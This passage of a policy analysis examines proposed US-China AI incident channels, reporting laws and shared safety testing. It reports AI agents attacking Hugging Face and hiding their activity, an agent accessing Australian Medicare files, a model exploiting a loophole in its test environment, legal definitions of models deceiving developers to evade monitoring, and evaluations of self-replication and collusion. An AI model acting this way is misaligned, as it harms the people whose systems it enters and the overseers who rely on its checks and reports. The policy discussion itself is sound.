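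The two governments probably keep talking for reasons other than the chip trade. Tariffs, farm goods and rare earths are more likely to bring the presidents together. Foreign chip suppliers were losing their share of the Chinese market in the same year that the AI talks resumed. Contacts between companies were also shrinking, and Razdan finds it paradoxical that the governments were pursuing a safety dialogue while many of the channels that had helped the two countries understand each other narrowed.

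Commercial ties also give the two countries more to argue about. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could violate US export rules. Beijing replied that the warning seriously undermined the trade deal the two governments had just reached in Geneva. Officials who meet because of trade may also spend their time on that rather than on AI safety.

The November rule may soon provide a better test of whether the chip dispute can block safety talks. If BIS published it on the expected date, the public has until about 18 January to comment, and companies have until about mid-February to get licences for existing arrangements. The trade truce expires on 10 January, after the Miami summit but before both deadlines, so Nvidia and other companies can press for changes to the rule while the governments negotiate over the truce. If Beijing cancels an AI session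 because of the rule, that will be much stronger evidence of a block than anything since Geneva.

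## Who reports an AI incident, and to whom

The chip dispute could end the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September, but a more basic weakness is that a government can only pass on what it knows. It usually learns of an AI incident from the company that built the model or the organisation the model harmed. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argues that the leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need.

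### From the company to the other government

A warning has to get through four steps. First, a company notices an event and connects it with its own model. Second, the company judges the event serious and tells its own government (incident reporting). Third, that government decides whether to tell the other country's government (incident notification). Fourth, the receiving government warns the hospitals, banks or companies at risk.

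If each of the four steps has an independent 80% chance of working in time, a warning has about a 41% chance of getting through. Making any one step perfect raises that only to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good telephone line between Washington and Beijing would not achieve much by itself.

Companies have reasons to hold back at every step of incident reporting. Looking for incidents costs money and can create legal trouble. A developer that records everything its agents do and pays people to read the records will find more incidents than a careless competitor, and a later lawsuit may depend on what it knew and when. Reporting deadlines often start when an incident is discovered, so a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Still, most developers want to know when their agents misbehave, and if they don't look, they risk hearing about it first from the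 victim.

A company that knows about an incident has to weigh how reporting it would affect its reputation and share price. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors of "existential" dangers from AI in the prospectus for its share sale. A general warning like that carries fairly little risk for the company. A report that a particular model broke into a particular hospital would draw attention from customers, competitors and the hospital's lawyers. But a company selling shares also has a reason to be open, because investors can sue if it hides something important from them.

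Officials decide whether to notify the other government, but they depend on the company's engineers for the technical account. The engineers will probably want to leave out how they trained the model and which safeguard failed, since a Chinese competitor might end up reading the account. Officials may agree for national security reasons. If the account leaves out too much, the other government learns that something has gone wrong but not what to look for.

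The government that receives a warning may not pass it on. Its security services may prefer to keep the warning to themselves, because a description of how a model got into one network could help someone get into another. The government could also publish the warning to embarrass the other country's industry. Companies that expect this will be less willing to report incidents to their own government.

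### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

OpenAI could not have sent a warning through a US-China channel during the attack, because it had not yet traced the attack to its own agents. The channel might have been more useful between 16 and 20 July if the victim had been Chinese. Beijing would have known about a large attack without knowing who was behind it, and might have suspected the US government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how, in such a case, either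 government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

With a channel, Beijing could at least have asked Washington about the agents. On 16 July, Washington could honestly have said only that it did not know, but CAISI could then have asked the five companies it has testing arrangements with to check their records, which might have saved a day or two. From 20 July, Washington could have told Beijing that the agents belonged to an American company and that no government had sent them.

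In the real case, both companies were American and OpenAI went public about a day after finding the cause, so a private message to Beijing would have gained little time. Chinese developers did have some interest, though. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (those adapted from other models) build on Chinese ones. Washington could have used a channel to tell Beijing whether Chinese developers needed to check their files.

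OpenAI took much longer to report that one of its agents had opened Australia's Medicare files on 18 June. It learned of this sometime in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. More than half of the delay therefore passed before OpenAI knew about the incident.

A direct line between Washington and Beijing had no obvious use in an Australian case. If the files had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US government still could not have notified Beijing before August. A duty to report within 72 hours would have saved 7 to 37 days. By August, Beijing might have found the intrusion itself, and it would have asked how long Washington had known. A late notification can look like an excuse, so officials would need proof of when the company told them.

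### What companies have to report

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress, according to Delo. In the White House accord on super intelligence, companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is a working group and not a regulator, is developing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and other incidents.

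California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier AI developers, while China's reporting rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general.

| Law | In force from | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 1 January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
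| RAISE Act, New York | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures, China | 1 November 2025 | Incident rated "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most network operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration (CAC); for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police |

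SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
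- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have one of certain causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

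These definitions leave out many incidents. A thief could copy the weights of Anthropic's best model, and California would not require a report unless someone was hurt. An agent could read a million medical records, which would be a serious breach of privacy but not a bodily injury. A developer that stopped an agent before it did any damage would usually have nothing to report, although near misses let other developers learn with the least harm.

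OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the Medicare case, since no injury is known. The Hugging Face case is less clear. VOA reports that the agents tried to conceal their activity, which might count as deception under the fourth heading. But the law covers deception only if the model deceived its own developer and the behaviour showed a higher catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could dispute both.

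Even when SB 53 applies, the report goes to a state agency in Sacramento. California may pass it to the federal government but does not have to. Bessent's officials could therefore hear late, or not at all, about an incident they are supposed to discuss with Beijing.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the incident will be exposed if it stays silent. Silence is then cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $40 million. A Californian fine would account for at most $1 million of that, so at least $39 million would have to come from customers, investors and courts. California has also tried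 to make reporting cheaper by exempting incident reports from public records requests.

Most network operators in China have 4 hours to report an incident, while a developer in California has 15 days. The Chinese rules allow lighter treatment for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, and heavier penalties for one that hid an incident with serious consequences. An incident is "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

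China's rules place the duty to report on whoever runs the affected network in China. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American website, the company's own network might be working perfectly, so it is doubtful whether the rules would require a report. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, points out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But a plan of this kind mainly covers how officials should respond once they know about an incident.

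Chinese officials may also find it hard to investigate an incident. Delo reports that many of the best technical experts work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal logs. Responsibility for AI is divided among several agencies, so a report could reach one office and never get to the diplomats.

Open-weight models are a problem for both systems. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what most of them do with it, and may never discover an incident. In that case only the victim can report it, and they may not know which model was involved. This matters especially for China, where most developers release their weights.

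Such incidents may not be limited to American developers. The Korea Times reports that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity test. It also reports that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder calls the behaviour of agents potentially "untrustworthy". But Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough yet to run into the risks that worry American developers. If they are not, most notifications will at first go from Washington to Beijing, and American companies may come to resent being the only ones to report incidents.

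### Which events would count

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident for the channel. Stanciuc reports that in September Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about incidents serious enough to be national security events. Whoever judges what national security requires would then decide which incidents to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would qualify.

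Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that each government could use the hotline to warn the other when it detects a rogue AI operating anywhere in the world, or when one of its own autonomous systems has done something that looks like an attack. The proposal came from the American side, although the headline presents it as joint, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

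Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offer the most precise definition of an AI incident. They define it as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, endangering life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

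In VOA, Paul Triolo names an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on events that cause major physical damage or economic losses, and gives the example of a hospital that has to close because an AI attacked it by accident. The table applies these three tests to five events, of which the first and last are real.

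| Event | Karson and Koh's definition | Triolo's example | Chan's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| An American agent opens medical files in a Chinese ministry | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Criminals steal a model's weights and spread them widely | Yes | No | Not until they cause harm |
| An AI-driven accident shuts down a hospital | Probably | Yes | Yes |
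| State hackers use AI to break into government agencies | No | Unclear | No |

Triolo's trigger would cover the summer's two cases, or their Chinese equivalents, but it might also cover too many others. In September, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour. Even if only 1% of 20,000 such cases involved unauthorised access, officials would have 200 to deal with. A high threshold would produce too few reports, and people who never use a line will not be good at using it when they have to.

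Karson and Koh deliberately exclude attacks that a government has attributed to the other state (last row), leaving them to other channels. They want this channel to deal with shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals. In a recent case, American officials believe that hackers linked to China probably used an AI tool called Artex against the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. China usually denies such accusations, and a channel that had to handle this dispute would soon be useless for anything else.

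The exclusion would be hard to apply in the first hours, however. American specialists linked the Artex attacks to China by the times of day the hackers worked and the kinds of network they chose. Such evidence takes time to collect and can only show that a culprit is probable. When an attack begins, nobody may know whether it comes from a state, a criminal or an agent that has escaped from a laboratory, which is when a government would most want to ask. A better rule might be to allow questions about any serious attack and move the matter elsewhere once there is good evidence that a state was responsible.

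The definition of an incident also affects who should answer the call. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or similarly critical systems, should quickly reach both presidents. Most other incidents should go to an engineer first. Tsinghua CISS published a proposal for the dialogue to use three categories of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two suit an emergency line fairly well. Systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, build up slowly and belong in ordinary meetings.

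### Proposals for the channel

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) bases its proposal on the Cold War hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries set up that direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a messenger to collect its telegrams. In 1971 the two countries agreed to use the line to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to give warning of planned missile launches.

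An AI hotline could use a new line or an existing one, and would cover military as well as civilian systems. Ruhl gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the US military would want to tell China that the drone's behavior was unintentional. In another example, China learns that an AI model from a laboratory in a third country has begun to make money on stock markets and try to access critical infrastructure, and calls Washington for help.

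Ruhl also suggests that each country could announce major training runs in advance, as it would a missile launch. At the time, a Biden executive order required American developers to report such runs to their government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this part of the proposal can no longer rely on that requirement. Companies would also find it much harder to accept than the rest, because announcing a training run reveals a developer's plans, while reporting a malfunction may not.

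The IAPS proposal, written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, is more modest. Karson and Koh want a voluntary channel for technical facts, without enforceable commitments or discussion of blame. The two governments would use it regularly outside emergencies to keep staff in practice. Voluntary notification should suit the Trump administration, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

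Three tiers would determine when and how the governments used the channel. Karson and Koh build on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one, so the tiers probably run from routine exchange to emergencies. They also want a common form for notifications, which could borrow from the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents. A form would help officials describe a runaway model in an emergency, particularly in translation.

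On the American side, the State Department would run the channel with CAISI's support. The department already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications, and an AI centre could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. CAISI matters most because it is the government's main contact with frontier developers. It would know which engineer to call when Beijing asked a question. It could also judge whether an incident reported by a company was serious, and remove trade secrets from the report before the State Department sent it on.

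The obvious candidates to handle incident reports in China are the Foreign Ministry, which has the diplomats, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more technical knowledge and is close to the leadership. If the CAC took the lead, a message could reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy. The CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state agency, and Karson and Koh think it should take part as a state agency.

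This design is sensible, but it does not match who is now in charge. Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade officials lead the talks, and the State Department and the Foreign Ministry are unlikely to get the channel without their consent. CAISI is also small. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Answering at any hour requires several shifts of qualified people, and CAISI would have to find them while continuing to test models.

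*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a related IAPS paper by Godek and Elmgren, proposes placing the channel within a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups on military and non-military matters.

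Reviewing past incidents may be the most useful of the four functions for companies and the most uncomfortable. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, officials could have asked why OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own agents and whether other developers would do better. The subgroups would include industry representatives, so company engineers could answer these questions themselves. A developer might be willing to answer CAISI but not Chinese officials, at least while lawsuits were possible.

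IAPS's two papers also differ on the military's role. Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, because political quarrels tend to interrupt military contacts first. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. The two ideas are compatible if the incident is clearly civilian or clearly military. If a civilian model broke into a military network, the incident would have to be reported through both channels, and the staff at each would have to know about the other.

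### Earlier hotlines

The United States and China already have presidential and defence hotlines for emergencies, but both have a poor record. War on the Rocks traces the presidential hotline to an announcement in April 1998 and the defence hotline to an agreement in February 2008.

According to Karson and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the presidential hotline after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues. The defence line was of no practical use, though China did not formally suspend it. When the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on the same line during the balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not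 connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

The defence line has reportedly worked at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the senior US military officer, reportedly used the line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl adds that most crisis communications are secret, so the public record may make the lines look worse than they are.

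In these cases, China did not answer when it was angry with the United States or wanted to show displeasure, but it did take a call that addressed its own fear. In 2023 its defence ministry said that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation, which suggests that the refusal was deliberate. An AI channel should therefore work best for accidents and worst for incidents that have already become a public quarrel. The Hugging Face attack was public before anyone knew the cause, so even an accident can quickly become a quarrel.

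Better procedures could remove some of the delay. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and for most of the Hugging Face attack, a caller would have had less time than that. Regular use would help too, because a junior official can answer a routine message without asking whether answering would look weak. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want the two countries to form a habit of talking before they need it.

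Procedures will not help if a government prefers to say nothing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would not share what had happened after a major AI incident, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Local officials in Wuhan had their own reasons to play down the outbreak, and a company may do the same with an AI incident, so Beijing may be slow to report one partly because it does not yet know what happened. The United States could also be tempted to keep quiet, especially if an American model had damaged something in China and nobody there had noticed.

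### Direct contact between companies and the other side

Some people want companies to share warnings without going through their governments. A column in The Korea Times argues for direct channels between companies and researchers in both countries. The American plan, which Stanciuc also mentions, would similarly have developers on both sides share information about threats.

Speed is the best reason for a company to report an incident directly to whoever is affected. If an OpenAI agent were loose in a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would need to know within minutes which accounts to close. OpenAI's engineers could tell it directly, while a message through CAISI, the State Department, the Foreign Ministry and the CAC would pass through four offices, each of which might check the wording. Security researchers already warn foreign companies about flaws in their software without going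 through diplomats.

Chinese companies risk government penalties if they report a problem abroad without promptly telling their own government. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. This was normal practice and helped users everywhere. The Chinese industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. A Chinese AI developer that discovered a dangerous incident would consider this penalty before reporting the incident to an American company such as OpenAI.

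American companies have their own reasons for caution. A technical explanation may fall under export controls, and company lawyers will want to review anything that admits fault. After Jensen Huang's troubles, few executives would want to warn Beijing before telling the White House.

Direct contact also cannot settle whether the US government was behind an intrusion, which is the question that makes an incident dangerous between states. OpenAI can say that the agent was its own and that nobody ordered the attack, but Beijing may not believe that the company would know of an order or be free to disclose it. Beijing would also doubt a denial from Washington, but only Washington can promise to restrain the company, offer to investigate or explain what its armed forces are doing.

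In a workable arrangement, the company would give the victim the facts needed to stop the damage and tell its own government at the same time. The governments would use the incident channel to discuss intent and any wider response. For the company to act quickly, the governments would have to agree in advance on what it may disclose in an emergency (for example, the affected accounts and the time of access, but not the model's design) and promise not to punish it for disclosing that information.

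A company could abuse such an exception by settling quietly with the victim and giving its government a milder account of the incident. Requiring the company to send the same text to both would make this harder. In the Medicare case, though, a direct route would have helped little unless OpenAI had also found the intrusion sooner, because its own engineers did not know about it until August.

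## Shared tests and technical standards

A good test can find a problem before a model is released, unlike an incident report, which companies make after the model has done something wrong. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects depends on the companies more than any other item on the agenda does, because they wrote most of the tests and largely decide who sees them.

### How a test becomes a law

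People use the phrase "safety standard" for four different things. A test method measures something about a model, for example by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions about pathogens. A technical standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out how to do something the same way every time. A company commitment is a promise, such as to run the pathogen test before each release, and a law requires the company to run it.

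A company's method can spread without government involvement. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing AI models and reducing their risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft wrote the list of risks it is based on, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built that list into its safety index. A developer that wants a good score now has a reason to adopt the two companies' view of what counts as a risk.

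Voluntary commitments can also become legal requirements. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Companies decide most of the content, but they must explain how they take national and international standards into account. Whoever writes those standards therefore has some influence over what the law means in practice.

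### What the two governments could exchange

Before the Shenzhen meeting, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would cover AI misuse, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The reports from Shenzhen do not mention anyone sharing test methods.

American officials have few methods of their own to offer, and their new benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. Their best work is on nuclear risks. Asia Society reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic jointly developed classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous nuclear questions. The method is reaching other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Government knowledge can therefore reach competing companies, though in this case a company had to turn it into something others could use.

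The Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) proposes that the two countries share their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings. They could discuss how to organise a "wet-lab proxy study", in which people with different levels of training try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance, some with a model's help and some using only published literature. They could also compare laboratory safety rules without revealing how the experts got the model to help. The essay would allow talks about content filters and usage restrictions, which are safeguards outside the model, but not about safeguards that require access to its inner workings.

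This division is sensible, but it limits what the exchange can achieve. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, while one who lets it try ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing it succeed. Two governments could therefore test the same model and honestly report opposite results. They can easily agree on the number of attempts, but better prompts may raise the 10% success rate itself, and both the essay and Singer favor keeping prompting tricks secret. The two countries can probably agree on comparable procedures well before they can trust each other's scores.

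Officials may also lack permission to share what they know. Under the June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer gives the government access to a model subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. An American official who learned a test method that way would probably need the company's permission to describe it to a Chinese counterpart, which gives developers something close to a veto over parts of the exchange.

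### How the United States tests its companies' models

American testing began with CAISI's voluntary agreements with five developers. The unit's new name includes "super intelligence", and it is struggling. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, even lower than Delo's figure. Chris Fall resigned as its head within months and still has no permanent successor. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which suggests that at least one developer sees a competent government tester as useful.

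The June order added a second route, limited to cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Treasury is one of three departments in charge of designing the framework, so Bessent should know how American testing works when he discusses it with He Lifeng. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only has to be consulted.

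The administration finished the framework in August and met OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about it, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The day before, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, had asked Trump to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may have to stay secret, but argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and invites regulatory capture.

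According to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), a Bloomberg report, OpenAI and Anthropic thought the reviews were inconsistent. The June order had promised a voluntary system, but the restrictions on Anthropic's models followed within weeks. Partly in response, Bessent proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American brokers, with their funding, under a government agency. The new body would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. Its rules could come to bind the whole industry, and American negotiators would then present Beijing with a system that the developers had largely designed.

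On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
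2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord, since developers would otherwise evaluate their own work. But the accord specifies no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could hire an auditor who spends a month trying to break its safeguards, while another could hire one who only reads its paperwork, and both would have kept their promise. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could close this gap. They also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the accord is only a commitment,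 which Trump called morally binding.

Government guidance has since become a little more specific. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they include a definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. American officials could offer Beijing this definition, although the agencies wrote it for companies, not for an incident channel.

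### How China tests its companies' models

Chinese developers have to pass a security assessment to register public services that could influence opinion with the Cyberspace Administration (CAC). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets the details. In 2024 the committee listed 31 risks in a technical document and told developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a separate set that it should not answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but a developer that ignored it would find it hard to register.

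*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a Chinese system of compulsory registration and testing that did not dramatically slow innovation. It says that experts from industry, academia and government drafted China's standards. A Chinese developer may therefore have more influence over the questions in its test than over its government's position in the talks.

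The 31 risks begin with threats to state power and socialist values, and include discrimination and breaches of business secrets and privacy. A model can pass without anyone measuring how well it could help someone design a pathogen. Beijing has begun to look at such dangers, but so far mostly through guidance. In September 2025, TC260 and the national cyber emergency centre published version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which has a system for grading risks. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, and it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

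Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, also signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. They promised, among other things, to set up teams to test their models for dangers before release. Like the White House accord, these commitments carry no penalty for breaking them, and outsiders have little way of telling who has kept them.

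### The demand for equal rules

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the New York meeting, CCTV set conditions for the talks in a post on the social media account Yuyuantantian. According to Bloomberg, the post demanded that the United States first prove that its AI companies were subject to "the same safety, disclosure and audit rules". The Chinese government did not hold to this condition, since the talks began on schedule while the American framework was still secret.

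The demand could mean either that American companies should face the same rules as Chinese ones, or that Washington should apply to its own companies whatever it asks of others. The table uses the first meaning, which is easier to check.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary under federal rules | Compulsory for most public generative AI services |
| Main subject of official tests | Cyber and other national security risks | Illegal and politically sensitive content |
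| Disclosure | Developers publish some results; CAISI has stopped | CAC lists registered services but not their detailed test results |
| Outside audit | Promised in the accord; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | No known general duty to audit for extreme risks |

The Chinese complaint is fair on the question of compulsion, because American developers can still choose whether the federal government tests their models. Washington's order on Fable 5 shows that it can be strict when it chooses, but companies cannot know in advance what would trigger another.

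The complaint is much less fair when applied to safety in the American sense. US government testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used standard ways of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Compulsory registration evidently had not prevented this. But the testers worked for a rival government and ran the downloaded models on their own computers, without any extra filters DeepSeek might use on its website. The figures are therefore better evidence about the models than about the service that the CAC regulates.

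Beijing would currently find American AI rules too weak, and Washington would find that Chinese tests mostly measure the wrong thing. If both countries insisted on equal rules before exchanging methods, they would never reach the exchange that might make their rules more alike.

### The Shanghai evaluation

The Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed research institute, has produced the best evidence that Chinese and American methods can converge. In July 2025 it tested 18 Chinese and American language models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The lab set two thresholds: a "yellow line," past which a model showed early signs of danger and needed stronger safeguards, and a "red line," past which it was too dangerous to release.

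No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* reports that the laboratory identified biological and chemical risks in most models. The laboratory itself wrote only that it could not rule out that most models had reached the yellow zone for these risks, and that a firm answer would need more detailed study.

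Jack Clark's remark that these results resembled Anthropic's is encouraging, because the company has no commercial reason to flatter a Chinese institute. But the resemblance is weaker evidence of independent agreement because the laboratory partly used public question sets from Western researchers, and teams that ask similar models similar questions tend to get similar answers. This may still be good enough for the talks, since officials need Chinese and American testers to use methods that both understand, and it matters less whether they invented them separately.

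The study has other limits. The laboratory tested American models from outside and could not see how their developers had trained them. Question sets measure a model's knowledge better than they measure what a person could do with its help. The results are also out of date. The tested models predate Mythos, which would probably have crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks that none of them crossed. The evaluation was not binding, and the Shanghai AI Lab cannot stop a release. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* also finds that China still lacks the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks.

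### Safety in parallel

Sheehan draws on this kind of convergence in a proposal he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. They would talk to improve this work and to learn what the other is doing, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not required.

He accepts that teaching a rival to test for a dangerous ability may help it build that ability, and suggests weighing that risk against the gain in safety. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. The United States could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of registering and testing models. He would not copy the Chinese rules, many of which conflict with free speech.

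Sheehan thinks the talks would not require trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans cannot take their word for it, but after several hours of technical questions the Americans can often tell whether the Chinese have really worked on the problem. Sheehan also opposes offering China chips in exchange for safety work, because a government that tests its models only as a favour to someone else will not do it well. He would walk away from the talks if chips were all Chinese officials wanted.

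One objection is that nobody can measure safety and capability well enough to use his 25-to-2 test. Officials would often have to rely on a company's estimate, and a developer who wanted to keep a method secret could claim that it would help China build better models. Officials could ask a second developer for an estimate, or discuss only the general approach, as Sheehan suggests when details are too risky.

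Another objection is that a government could send a very well-informed team to the talks and still let its companies release whatever they like. Sheehan concedes this and treats what the Americans learn as one source of information among several.

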